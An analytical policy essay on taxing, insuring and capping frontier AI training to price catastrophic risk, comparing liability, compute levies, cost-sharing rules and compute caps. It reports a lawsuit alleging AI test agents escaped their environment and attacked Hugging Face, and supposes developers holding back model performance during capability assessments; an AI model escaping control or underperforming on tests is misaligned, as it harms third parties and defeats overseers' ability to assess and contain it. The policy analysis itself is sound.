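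Cristian Trout, a researcher who shares the scheme's aim, is probably its strongest critic. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts' estimates of the link between small accidents and large ones to be ad hoc and to vary widely, so developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety. Weil replies to the general worry about juries that unbiased errors do little harm, because a developer responds to the award it expects. This answers the objection about variation only when a company can pay every award. Otherwise, an award larger than the company's assets deters it no more than one equal to them, so widely varying awards deter it less than their average suggests.

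Weil also argues for liability over the kind of levy considered here. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, but two AI systems of equal size may carry very different risks, and a tax on size charges a careful developer as much as a reckless one. Victims of AI can also often identify the system that harmed them, while victims of climate change cannot identify whose emissions did. These are good reasons to prefer liability for harms that leave someone able to sue and someone able to pay, but they do little to fill the gap in the bottom row of the table.

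Weil proposes to narrow that gap with compulsory insurance. In February, Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would set out a framework of strict liability, punitive damages and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that underestimates the risk would then have to get coverage from an insurer that doesn't underestimate it. The requirement could stop a training run that no insurer would cover at an affordable price, so for the largest risks it would work more like a licence than a way to raise money.

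### A government that sells the insurance

Trout would have the government insure what private companies cannot. Developers would have to pay a fee for each training run above a set level of effective compute, meaning FLOP multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. The fee would reflect the expected cost of disasters that no private insurer would cover. Trout describes the fee as insurance or, from another angle, as a Pigouvian tax.

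A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey. In one of Trout's sample questions, they estimate the likelihood that an AI trained on a given amount of compute will cause a particular disaster within a set period. Repeating that question for several amounts of compute would produce something like a harm curve.

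Nobody can check such answers against events, so Trout relies on a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give an answer and predict how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of respondents choose "above 1%" when the group expected only 15% to choose it, that answer scores well. Under certain conditions, people who expect most others to be honest do best by answering honestly.

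Developers gain from a low fee, so Trout suggests larger rewards for informative answers, or leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. But if a developer's answers affect only its rivals' fees, it has a reason to exaggerate. Trout's other safeguard, a large majority of independent experts, seems more dependable, though even honest answers would be limited by what the experts know.

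Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear plants paid for government cover because they depended only on a plant's maximum power. Operators could lower their fees by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. A fee that depended only on effective compute would have the same fault. To avoid it, the agency would have to set each developer's fee individually, taking its safeguards into account.

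The revenue would pay for safety research. Since one developer's research helps all of them, each has a reason to let the others pay. Trout would correct this with a matching rule called quadratic financing, which sets a project's total funding at the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers give $4 million each, the government adds $80 million to bring the total to $100 million. If one developer gives the full $20 million alone, the government adds nothing. The rule favours projects that many developers value, but five companies could easily agree to support one another's projects, so Trout adds protections against collusion.

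A private insurer can charge the expected loss because it covers thousands of houses that won't all burn down together, so premiums from the rest pay for the few that do. No such pool exists for a global catastrophe. After ten years of $1 trillion annual premiums, a fund that had spent nothing would hold about a tenth of the $100 trillion loss before interest, and Trout's fund would have spent much of its income on research. To cover a loss of that size, the government would have to rely on taxing and borrowing afterwards. Trout notes that governments would be as unable as anyone else to pay for extinction. The fee can still make developers more careful, but a fee charged for that purpose is a corrective levy, so its rate should follow the harm that further training adds.

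### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over roughly the kind of accident Weil has in mind. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards.

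California is suing OpenAI under its existing statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against the practices it is challenging, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from those practices. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

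None of these remedies depends on how much worse the accident could have been. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would be $400,000. If it counted misled customers instead, a million of them would bring the maximum to $5 billion. Neither sum would be related to expected harm. The order to change the company's practices and the profits it might have to surrender could matter far more than the penalties.

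The Attorney General of California also argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. That claim concerns the cost of precautions, which people pay even if no disaster follows. The suit is therefore a useful test of whether ordinary law can change a developer's behaviour after a near miss, but a win for California would not establish that developers owe money for catastrophes that didn't happen.

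Florida's suit against OpenAI is closer to a conventional claim for harm. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state pleads negligence and strict liability, among other grounds, and seeks damages as well as penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

### Small charges that fill a fund

Lawsuits are slow, and some of those who cause harm disappear or go bankrupt. For several hazards, the United States has instead charged a whole industry a small fee per unit and put the money into a fund.

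| Fund | Charge | Meant to cover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | 5 cents a barrel in 1990, 9 cents from 2017 | Clean-up and damage when the spiller is unknown, can't pay or has reached its liability limit | Enough for ordinary spills but not for the largest |
| Nuclear Waste Fund | 0.1 cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, until 2014 | A permanent store for used fuel | Tens of billions of dollars, but no store |
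| Deposit Insurance Fund | Under rates set for 2023, about 2.5 to 42 cents a year per $100 of a bank's liabilities, depending on risk | Insured deposits in failed banks | Depositors got their money, but the fund fell below zero in 2009 |

Congress set up the oil tax in its current form after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989. At 9 cents a barrel, it raises roughly half a billion dollars a year for a fund that, under the 1990 law, could pay at most $1 billion for one spill. The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 cost BP about $65 billion, or some 130 years of revenue from the tax. Victims received compensation on that scale because BP was rich enough to pay. The fund supplemented liability, much as the tax does in Shavell's model, but could not have replaced it.

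The nuclear waste fee came closest to covering the full cost, but collecting it didn't get the waste disposed of. The law required the Energy Department to check every year whether the fee would pay for disposal in full and to propose a change if it wouldn't. The fee raised about $750 million a year, but the government missed its 1998 deadline for taking the fuel and later abandoned its chosen site in Nevada. A federal court ended the fee after the department, which had no plan for disposal, failed to justify it. Taxpayers have since paid electricity companies more than $10 billion in damages for the delay.

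The deposit insurance fund shows how a revenue target can distort a price. From 1996 to 2006, the law prevented the fund's managers from charging most healthy banks while the fund was above its target, so more than nine in ten banks paid nothing even though they still posed risks. In the financial crisis, the fund fell from $52 billion in early 2008 to a deficit of about $21 billion at the end of 2009, and banks had to pay three years of premiums in advance. Premiums were therefore lowest while risk was building up, and they peaked when banks could least afford them. An AI catastrophe fund would have the same problem if it stopped charging once it was full.

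All of these charges are small compared with the price of what they apply to. Nine cents is about a tenth of one percent of a barrel's price, and the waste fee was around one percent of what households pay for electricity. Hardly anyone used less oil or nuclear power because of them, so the revenue was steady, but the charges did little to reduce the hazards.

### The cap on nuclear liability

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the three layers of the American nuclear liability system, which goes back to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry together covers about $13 billion more, and the government promises to cover the rest. Reactor owners pay for the industry's layer after an accident, and every owner is billed even if the accident happened at someone else's plant.

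*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act caps the industry's liability at the amount of insurance available to it. In Europe, the Paris Convention also provides compensation in layers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the minimum amounts as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from other member states, for a total of €1.5 billion.

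*Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits the American system with making private investment in nuclear power possible and reports that it has earned the government a little money. But the system has never had to pay for a large accident. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million. Japan's government estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, or roughly $190 billion. The first two layers of the American system would cover about 7% of a loss that size.

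In a companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) recommends a similar system for frontier AI, with strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance. One argument for insurance is that the developers who move fastest probably underestimate the risk most, and a premium turns their vague future cost into a definite present one. Insurers would also inspect developers and pay for research, as nuclear insurers do, because they would have few past accidents to base their prices on. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* points out that people would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident.

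The weak point in Trout's proposal is the case for the cap. Trout argues that a limit far above $200 billion would not make developers take more care and would only reduce their activity. But a corrective levy is meant partly to reduce training whose harm exceeds its benefit. In the worked example, a $200 billion cap would also leave nearly all of the harm uncovered. A 1% annual chance of paying $200 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion a year, compared with total expected harm of $1 trillion. Trout leaves the remainder to the government scheme, so the fee on uninsurable risk would have to cover almost all of the expected harm.

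### Dividing a total among developers

A government that collects a levy equal to total expected harm has to divide it among developers. Suppose one developer uses 9 × 10^27 FLOP, another uses 10^27, and expected harm follows the logarithmic curve in their combined compute.

| Rule | Large developer | Small developer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal rate of $14.50 per block | $130 billion | $14.5 billion | $145 billion |
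| Each developer's incremental harm | $333 billion | $15 billion | $349 billion |
| Average cost | $900 billion | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Shapley value | $659 billion | $341 billion | $1,000 billion |

The average-cost rule divides the total in proportion to compute. It is simple, and a company can't lower its bill by splitting into subsidiaries or merging with a rival.

Under the Shapley value, each developer pays the average harm it adds across every order in which the developers might have arrived. The small developer adds $667 billion when it comes first and $15 billion when it comes second, so it pays $341 billion. That is $341 per block, compared with $73 for the large developer, because early compute does most of the harm on this curve and each developer counts as early half of the time. On the quadratic curve, the Shapley value gives the same shares as average cost.

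A well-known use of the Shapley value is to share the cost of an airport runway, whose length depends on the largest aircraft. The same method works when AI risk depends only on the largest training run. Suppose three developers have runs of 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP. On the logarithmic curve, each tenfold step above 10^25 FLOP adds $333 billion. All three developers share the first step, the two largest share the second, and the largest pays for the third alone. Their bills are $111 billion, $278 billion and $611 billion.

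If two developers each train with 10^28 FLOP, they pay $500 billion each, although each can truthfully say its own run adds nothing. If each run is worth $400 billion, neither developer would go ahead, and society would be better off. But the rule fails for the two racing developers, because an equal split lets both go ahead when only one should.

The Aumann–Shapley rule, which extends the idea to quantities that can vary continuously, adds compute a little at a time and averages the marginal harm from zero up to the actual total. If every FLOP counts alike, the price is

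(1 / F) × [H(F) − H(0)] = H(F) / F

because expected harm is zero without training. That is simply average cost, or $100 per block in the example. The rule gives a new answer only when different kinds of activity contribute to one total. For instance, suppose expected harm is proportional to the compute used for training and to the square of the compute used to run trained models. Marginal charges on both would collect three times the total harm. The Aumann–Shapley rule scales them down, so training pays a third of the $1 trillion and running the models pays two thirds.

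All these rules can collect the right sum while giving developers the wrong incentive. Under average cost, a developer with a share s of all compute pays

(1 − s) × average harm + s × marginal harm

for one more block, because its extra compute also changes the average that it pays on the rest. With a tenth of the compute, it pays about $91 at the margin on the logarithmic curve, where the block does $14.50 of harm, and $110 on the quadratic curve, where it does $200. Only a developer that did all the training would face the correct price. A government could keep the marginal rate and use one of the rules to divide a fixed charge for the shortfall, based on compute from an earlier year that developers can no longer change. If they expect the charge to return, though, they will treat it as part of the price of compute.

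### A levy that shrinks its own base

Dividing the total expected harm across all training compute assumes that developers will keep training under the levy. A levy of $100 per block would raise the full $1 trillion of expected harm if developers still used 10^28 FLOP. But it would raise the price of compute about 72-fold, from roughly $1.40 to $101.40 per block. If demand fell in proportion, developers would use only about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the levy would collect about $14 billion.

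How much harm remains depends on the curve.

| Harm curve | Remaining expected harm | Levy revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $14 billion | $14 billion |
| Quadratic | $0.2 billion | $14 billion |
| Logarithmic | $380 billion | $14 billion |
| Saturating | $67 billion | $14 billion |

On the logarithmic curve, the levy covers less than 4% of the remaining expected harm. Raising the rate doesn't help much, because with this kind of demand developers spend the same $14 billion in total on compute and the levy at any price, so no rate can collect more than that. A rate of about $1,260 per block would cover the remaining harm, but it would be very nearly a ban, since training would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the point at which the risk begins. In DICE, by contrast, Fries found no carbon price that covered all costs, because some costs remained even without emissions.

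Nobody knows how demand would respond to such a price, and the revenue depends heavily on that response. These are the results of the same $100 levy on the logarithmic curve.

| Response of demand | Compute (FLOP) | Revenue | Remaining expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^28 | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion |
| The straight-line benefit curve used earlier | 6.7 × 10^27 | $667 billion | $941 billion |
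| Falls with the square root of the price | 1.2 × 10^27 | $117 billion | $690 billion |
| Falls in proportion to the price | 1.4 × 10^26 | $14 billion | $380 billion |

In the first two rows, developers would have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars a year on top of their other costs. It is hard to imagine them paying that much when the compute itself costs $14 billion, unless the models are worth far more than developers now spend on training them.

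The levy in the last row could not realistically fund compensation, because it would take about 7,000 years to collect $100 trillion. A government that wants to promise compensation for a loss of that size has to rely on general taxes and borrowing, and should admit that even those may fail.

The same levy works very well as a deterrent. It lowers expected harm by $620 billion a year, while the training that developers give up would have been worth only about $46 billion more than its compute cost. Revenue is low because the levy deters so much training. If demand is this sensitive to price, all training above 10^25 FLOP yields about $82 billion a year in benefits after compute costs, against $1 trillion of expected harm, so the government would have good reason to stop it altogether.

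A fee for prevention avoids the problem because it can be small. A fee of ten cents per block raises the price of compute by about 7%. Even if demand falls in proportion, the fee collects about $930 million of the $1 billion the programme needs.

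## What a tax on compute can and cannot reach

Every rate discussed so far depends on a count of training FLOP. Politicians and researchers proposed dozens of AI taxes in 2025 and 2026, but few would tax training FLOP, and none of the main bills before the US Congress bases its rate on the risk of catastrophe. A levy on training FLOP with a rate based on that risk would soon misprice it, because the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year. Developers could also avoid the levy by running their models for longer, copying other models or training abroad. Most of these methods save more money as the rate rises, so they would weaken the higher rate most. If harm rises more slowly than compute, the higher rate is the one that covers total expected harm.

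### What the current proposals tax

Most economists who write about AI taxes are thinking about public revenue. In *Future tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider final services suitable for taxation, but not productive capital. According to Albrecht, they compare a tax on compute to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, and Korinek expects it to raise only "a little bit of money". Their working paper, *Public finance*, also considers a future in which autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of resources. It treats the tax on those systems as a harvesting problem, in which the best rate depends on how heavily people discount the future, not on the chance of a disaster.

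*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage charge on the tokens that final customers buy, to replace the revenue governments lose when AI displaces workers. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose giving companies tradable allowances for the computation they use to run models. The allowances are meant to reward efficiency, cut emissions and help academics and small firms compete.

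The bills in Congress have similar aims. The table is based on summaries by Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, and Bramwell (2026), in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*.

| Sponsor | What the bill would tax | Use of the money | Basis of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | Tokens | Jobs in care, housing, research and infrastructure | The unemployment rate |
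| Salinas | Electricity in data centres above one megawatt | Could include housing, public lands and waste clean-up | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
| Wyden | Data-centre operators | Priority to people harmed by AI's economic effects | Gross receipts, in the August draft |
| Sanders | Large AI companies, once | A public wealth fund | Company stock |

The Salinas tax would cover training as well as use, so it can be converted into the units of the worked example. An H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and needs about 42 minutes for a block of 10^18 FLOP. That is roughly one kilowatt-hour, so the tax comes to about one cent per block. The tax on the example's full year of frontier training would be around $100 million. Even the lowest marginal rate among the four smooth harm curves, which comes from the saturating curve, is $3.40 per block.

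*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and products, four on automation and five general tax reforms. None is a charge per FLOP of training. Ramzanali's reasons for taxing AI include revenue, the costs data centres impose on their neighbours, layoffs, speculative investment and concentrated power. The summary does not include catastrophe among these reasons.

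Faivre and Cen suggest taxing excess or windfall profits to address the dangers of large models, but they acknowledge that such taxes do not price particular harms at the margin. These taxes also miss some of the most important companies. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A developer could therefore take a large risk with a loss-making model and owe no tax on profits.

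### Proposals aimed at the danger

A few older proposals target dangerous training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was new, responds to a suggestion to tax each call to a language model. Mowshowitz argues that a fixed charge per call would push developers to build the most powerful model possible, to make each call worth the tax. Mowshowitz argues that it would be better to tax training runs, with a bill that rises faster than the model's size, compute and data, but proposes no particular rate. A bill like this suits the quadratic harm curve. On the logarithmic and saturating curves, the bill should rise more slowly than compute, because each further block adds less harm.

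In the linear form of Sammet and Wale's formula, the fee is a constant multiplied by the number of parameters and the amount of new training data, with an exemption for small models. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so this is close to a FLOP tax. The main difference is that the fee depends on the size of the dataset, so a developer that trained on the same data several times would pay for it only once.

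To illustrate the formula, they choose the constant so that the fee for a model with 175 billion parameters would be $1 billion, 200 times their figure for its training cost. GPT-3 had that many parameters and took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the fee would be around $3,200 per block. At that rate, the fee for the example's year of training would be about $32 trillion. They chose the $1 billion to make such models unattractive, without estimating the probability or size of a catastrophe. Among the proposals considered here, only Trout's fee on uninsurable risk would base its rate on such estimates, and no government has adopted it.

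Albrecht's case against compute taxes is strongest against the proposals meant to raise revenue. Compute is an input to many activities, such as drug discovery and weather forecasting. By a standard result in tax theory, due to Diamond and Mirrlees, governments should tax final consumption rather than inputs. Albrecht adds that data centres are capital, that a tax on mobile capital falls largely on workers, and that lawmakers would struggle to define taxable compute, since a graphics chip can be used to train a language model or to render a video game.

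The Diamond–Mirrlees argument assumes that the price of an input already reflects its cost to society. If training carries an unpriced risk, a levy on it corrects production instead of distorting it. Defining what to tax is also easier when the levy applies only to the largest runs, because other uses of compute, such as video games, don't need 10^25 FLOP. But Albrecht's point about relocation applies to a levy for any purpose.

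### Better algorithms

Software progress lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, and Irwin and colleagues use this as an argument against taxing FLOP. If a provider halves the computation needed to generate a thousand tokens, its FLOP tax on those tokens also halves, although they displace just as much human work. Likewise, if a developer halves the computation needed to train a model with a dangerous capability, its tax halves although the capability is just as dangerous.

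Estimates of the speed of this progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an improvement of two- to sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues find a central rate of about sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50, and about ninefold for frontier models alone. Anson Ho later guessed tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

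Suppose a government introduces a levy of $100 per block when a capability takes 10^28 FLOP to reach. A developer would then pay $1 trillion in levy to reach it. The table shows what happens if the rate never changes.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a third of the compute is enough | Levy on the same capability after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 16 months | $201 billion |
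| 6-fold | 7 months | $28 billion |
| 10-fold | 6 months | $10 billion |
| 60-fold | 3 months | $0.3 billion |

How the rate should change depends on the harm curve. If risk depends on effective compute, which is FLOP (F) times an efficiency factor (A), then expected harm is H(A × F) and one more FLOP adds A × H′(A × F). The next table assumes that efficiency has tripled while developers still use 10^28 FLOP a year.

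| Harm curve | Marginal rate before | Marginal rate after | Cost-covering rate before | Cost-covering rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $100 | $300 | $100 | $300 |
| Quadratic | $200 | $1,800 | $100 | $900 |
| Logarithmic | $14.50 | $14.50 | $100 | $116 |
| Saturating | $3.40 | under 1 cent | $100 | $101 |

Better algorithms therefore make both rates too low on the first two curves. On the logarithmic curve, only the cost-covering rate becomes too low. The marginal rate doesn't change, because each FLOP is more effective but adds to a larger effective total, and the two effects cancel exactly. On the saturating curve, the marginal rate becomes too high because the risk is even closer to its ceiling.

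Growth in compute can also change the correct rate. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose total training compute per year grows equally fast, efficiency improves tenfold, and the harm elasticity stays somewhere between one third and one. After a year, the correct marginal and cost-covering rates would each be between 0.74 and 10 times their original level, so a fixed rate could be somewhat too high or far too low.

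This drift would happen at any tax rate, but a high rate could speed it up. In the example, a method that halves the FLOP needed saves a developer 70 cents per original block in computing costs, but $50.70 with a levy of $100. Bornstein and Bedi want this kind of incentive, and point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which came close to frontier performance at a fraction of the usual cost under American chip export controls. That response undermines a levy on catastrophe risk, because developers still reach the capability but pay less tax.

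Some evidence suggests the opposite effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. According to Epoch AI, a modern design in the experiments was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If progress depends on scale in this way, a levy that slowed the growth of compute would slow software progress too. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the estimate of 2.2-fold yearly progress extrapolates from them to 10^23. The experiments also leave out better data and later stages of training, which Ho thinks account for much of the recent gain.

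### Longer use and copied models

A model can become more capable after training if its developer lets it compute for longer before it answers. Answering requests already takes a lot of compute. Bornstein and Bedi assume that OpenAI receives 2.5 billion requests a day and uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP on each, or roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year. That is more than Grok 4's training run used, and it excludes the extra compute used by models that reason at length.

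A levy on training alone encourages developers to substitute untaxed computation, and a higher rate, whether marginal or cost-covering, encourages more of it. Suppose that for every $100 of expected harm prevented by reducing training, longer use of models adds back $30. Giving up a block of training then prevents only $70 of harm, so a marginal rate of $100 is too high. In general, the best rate is marginal harm multiplied by one minus the share that reappears elsewhere. A cost-covering rate is wrong for the further reason that it charges training for harm that comes from how people run existing models. If that harm is half of the year's expected total of $1 trillion, a levy of $100 per block still recovers the full $1 trillion from training.

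Taxing use as well would solve this in theory, but such a tax would be hard to enforce. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody can prove to a suspicious government that every copy has been deleted. A tax authority could find the large services that sell tokens but would have trouble finding a dangerous model on a small private cluster. This is a good reason to charge before or during training, even though much of the harm would come later.

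Copying creates a different gap in the tax's reach. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with only 3% of the compute. If a frontier model that took 10^27 FLOP could be copied with the same share of compute, a tax of $100 per 10^18 FLOP would charge its developer $100 billion and the copier $3 billion. This may overstate the difference, since DistilBERT was a small model and its figures may not hold at the frontier.

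Whether $3 billion is too little depends on how much risk the copy adds. An equally capable copy adds none if danger comes only from the most capable model. But if the copier has worse safeguards, the copy could add nearly as much risk as the original, and the marginal rate on the few FLOP used to make it should be around thirty times higher. A cost-covering levy can still raise the right total then, but it collects too much of it from the original developer. Raising the rate makes the problem worse under both rules, because companies then save more by copying.

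When someone trains an existing model further, Sammet and Wale count the data already used to train it. But they define a new model as one whose parameters start out constant or random. A distilled copy can start that way, so the formula would charge for the teacher outputs used to train the copy, but not for the teacher's own training.

### Safety work

Developers also use compute to make models safer, for example by training them to refuse dangerous requests. A tax on all training compute charges the full rate for this work. Faivre and Cen raise a related concern that companies adapting other developers' models might skip useful further training and use the models unchanged.

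If an extra 5% of compute halved the risk from the example's year of training, it would cost $0.7 billion and spare society $500 billion of expected harm. A levy of $100 per block would add $50 billion to the developer's cost, and a levy of $14.50 would add about $7 billion. The developer would not pay less under either levy for making its model safer.

Charging either marginal or total expected harm sets the wrong rate for compute used for safety training. The correct charge for that compute is negative, so a higher rate makes the error larger. Exempting safety training would remove the penalty, but developers would then describe as much of their training as possible as safety work. Much of it would be hard to classify, because the same training session may make a model both more reliable at following instructions and more capable.

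### Split and hidden runs

Splitting a training run into parts does not change the bill under a flat levy, whether the rate is marginal or cost-covering, because the total FLOP stay the same. Under a rate that rises with the size of the run, such as the one Mowshowitz wants, splitting lowers the bill. If each run were charged separately on the quadratic curve, declaring one run as ten equal ones would cut the bill by nine tenths.

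Splitting a model into parts to reduce the tax helps a developer only if the parts can be combined afterwards. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal suggests training components separately and then combining them, but one reply doubts that this would work for the most capable systems. Sammet and Wale's linear formula already deals with a related tactic, training one model in several stages on small pieces of data.

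Hidden runs are harder to deal with. With better distributed training methods, a developer could split one run across many clusters, each too small to attract attention. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring starts, or having internet providers look for the resulting data traffic. A determined developer might evade all three. Under either rule, a developer pays nothing for FLOP that nobody counts, and a higher rate increases the reward for hiding them.

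### Relocation

Critics of every kind of AI tax warn that companies will leave. Albrecht expects training to move to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap electricity and low taxes. In Leddy's survey of the bills, analysts at the Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute say much the same about data centres. The warning is credible at the amounts in the example, where even the levy of $14.50 per block is about ten times the price of the computation.

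Moving training abroad removes local harms, such as a data centre's effect on electricity bills, but a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous to the taxing country wherever it was trained. If 60 of every 100 blocks that a levy drives out reappear abroad with the same risk, the best marginal rate falls from $100 to $40 per block, and it falls further if safeguards abroad are weaker. A cost-covering rate rises instead, because a government that wants the same revenue from fewer blocks has to charge more for each, which drives out still more training.

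Bornstein and Bedi explain that most leading emissions trading systems give companies free allowances to discourage them from moving to places with laxer rules. An AI levy could similarly give each developer that stays a fixed number of tax-free blocks. The developer would still pay the full marginal rate on its last block, so its incentive to train less would hardly change, but it would have much less reason to leave. A cost-covering levy can't offer this exemption because it would then raise too little to cover the cost.

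A government could also tax models where people use them. Irwin and colleagues favour this for token taxes because it lets countries without AI companies share in the revenue. A catastrophe levy could charge a foreign developer for its training FLOP when it begins selling the model in the country. Mowshowitz likewise suggests checking whether someone has paid the tax on a model in use. Companies that need large markets would then lose most of the advantage of training abroad. The levy would not reach a model whose developer never sells it in the country. It might also provoke retaliation, since the United States has already threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services.

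### Rates that follow capability tests

A government could keep a levy up to date by raising the rate per FLOP as models become more capable at a given level of compute. Casar's bill already does something similar for jobs by linking its token tax to official unemployment figures. No agency publishes a comparable figure for catastrophe risk, so a tax authority would have to use a substitute such as Epoch AI's *Capabilities index*, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

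The adjustment would be sensitive to small errors in the estimated slope of capability against log compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 0.3 points a year to a model's capability score at constant compute. With their slope of 0.168 points per unit of log compute, the efficiency factor for one year is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. If the true slope were 0.12, the factor would be about 12 after one year and 140 after two, compared with about 4.4 and 20 if it were 0.20.

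Developers now compete for high test scores, which may overstate what their models can do outside the tests. If a high score raised the tax, they would have a new reason to hold back a model's performance until the assessment was over. At $100 per block, a result that halved the efficiency factor would save $500 billion on the example's year of training. The authority would therefore need its own secret tests and access to the model during development.

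The marginal rule has a small advantage because it needs no adjustment for efficiency on the logarithmic curve. The cost-covering rate always needs one, since total expected harm rises on all four curves. But a government that didn't know which curve it faced could not safely leave the marginal rate unadjusted.

### Rebates for safer models

Faivre and Cen describe reduced tax rates for systems that do well on tests of safety or fairness. Such a rebate could make the tax account for safety work. If inspectors confirm that a safeguard halves the chance of catastrophe at every level of compute, marginal and total expected harm both halve, so a 50% discount is correct under either rule.

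Lower risk is hard to prove because a company might pass the official test while changing little about the underlying risk. Faivre and Cen warn that someone would have to update the tests and watch for gaming. A higher tax makes a misleading pass more valuable. For the example's year of training, a 50% discount is worth about $72 billion at $14.50 per block and $500 billion at $100.

Bornstein and Bedi mention a version that would need no test in advance. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. This could work well for frequent, modest accidents. But if each model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, 99 developers in 100 would get their deposits back, however careless they had been. The deposit would have to be $100 trillion for a developer's expected loss to equal $1 trillion. A discount for precautions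 that inspectors can check is more practical, even if inspectors can only roughly estimate how much each precaution reduces the risk.

### A cap on training compute

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, proposes that governments ban training above a fixed amount of compute instead of putting a price on it. Governments would gather all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips and verify one another's compliance. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient or easier to distribute, which a tax on FLOP would not do.

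A cap can be set without estimating the slope of the harm curve, but it too goes out of date as algorithms improve. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a government would have to lower a limit of 10^26 FLOP to about 10^25 after two years to hold capability at the same level. If efficiency improved sixtyfold a year, the limit would have to fall to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Barnett therefore thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would require some restriction on research. That restriction would be hard to enforce, particularly once AI systems could do the research themselves.

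A developer can escape either a levy or a national cap by moving abroad, so both policies need other countries to take part. Within the country, they fail differently. A levy that is too low lets a rich developer pay for a run that should not happen. A cap stops that run no matter how much the developer would pay, but it also stops runs whose benefits exceed their risks. The cap is the only option here that doesn't require officials to put a dollar value on the danger.

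A government can start tracking AI chips before it chooses between a cap and a tax. Most of these chips are still in relatively few large data centres, and only a small number of factories make the most advanced ones. Tracking the chips now would give inspectors the records they need to enforce a cap and give a tax authority its count of FLOP.
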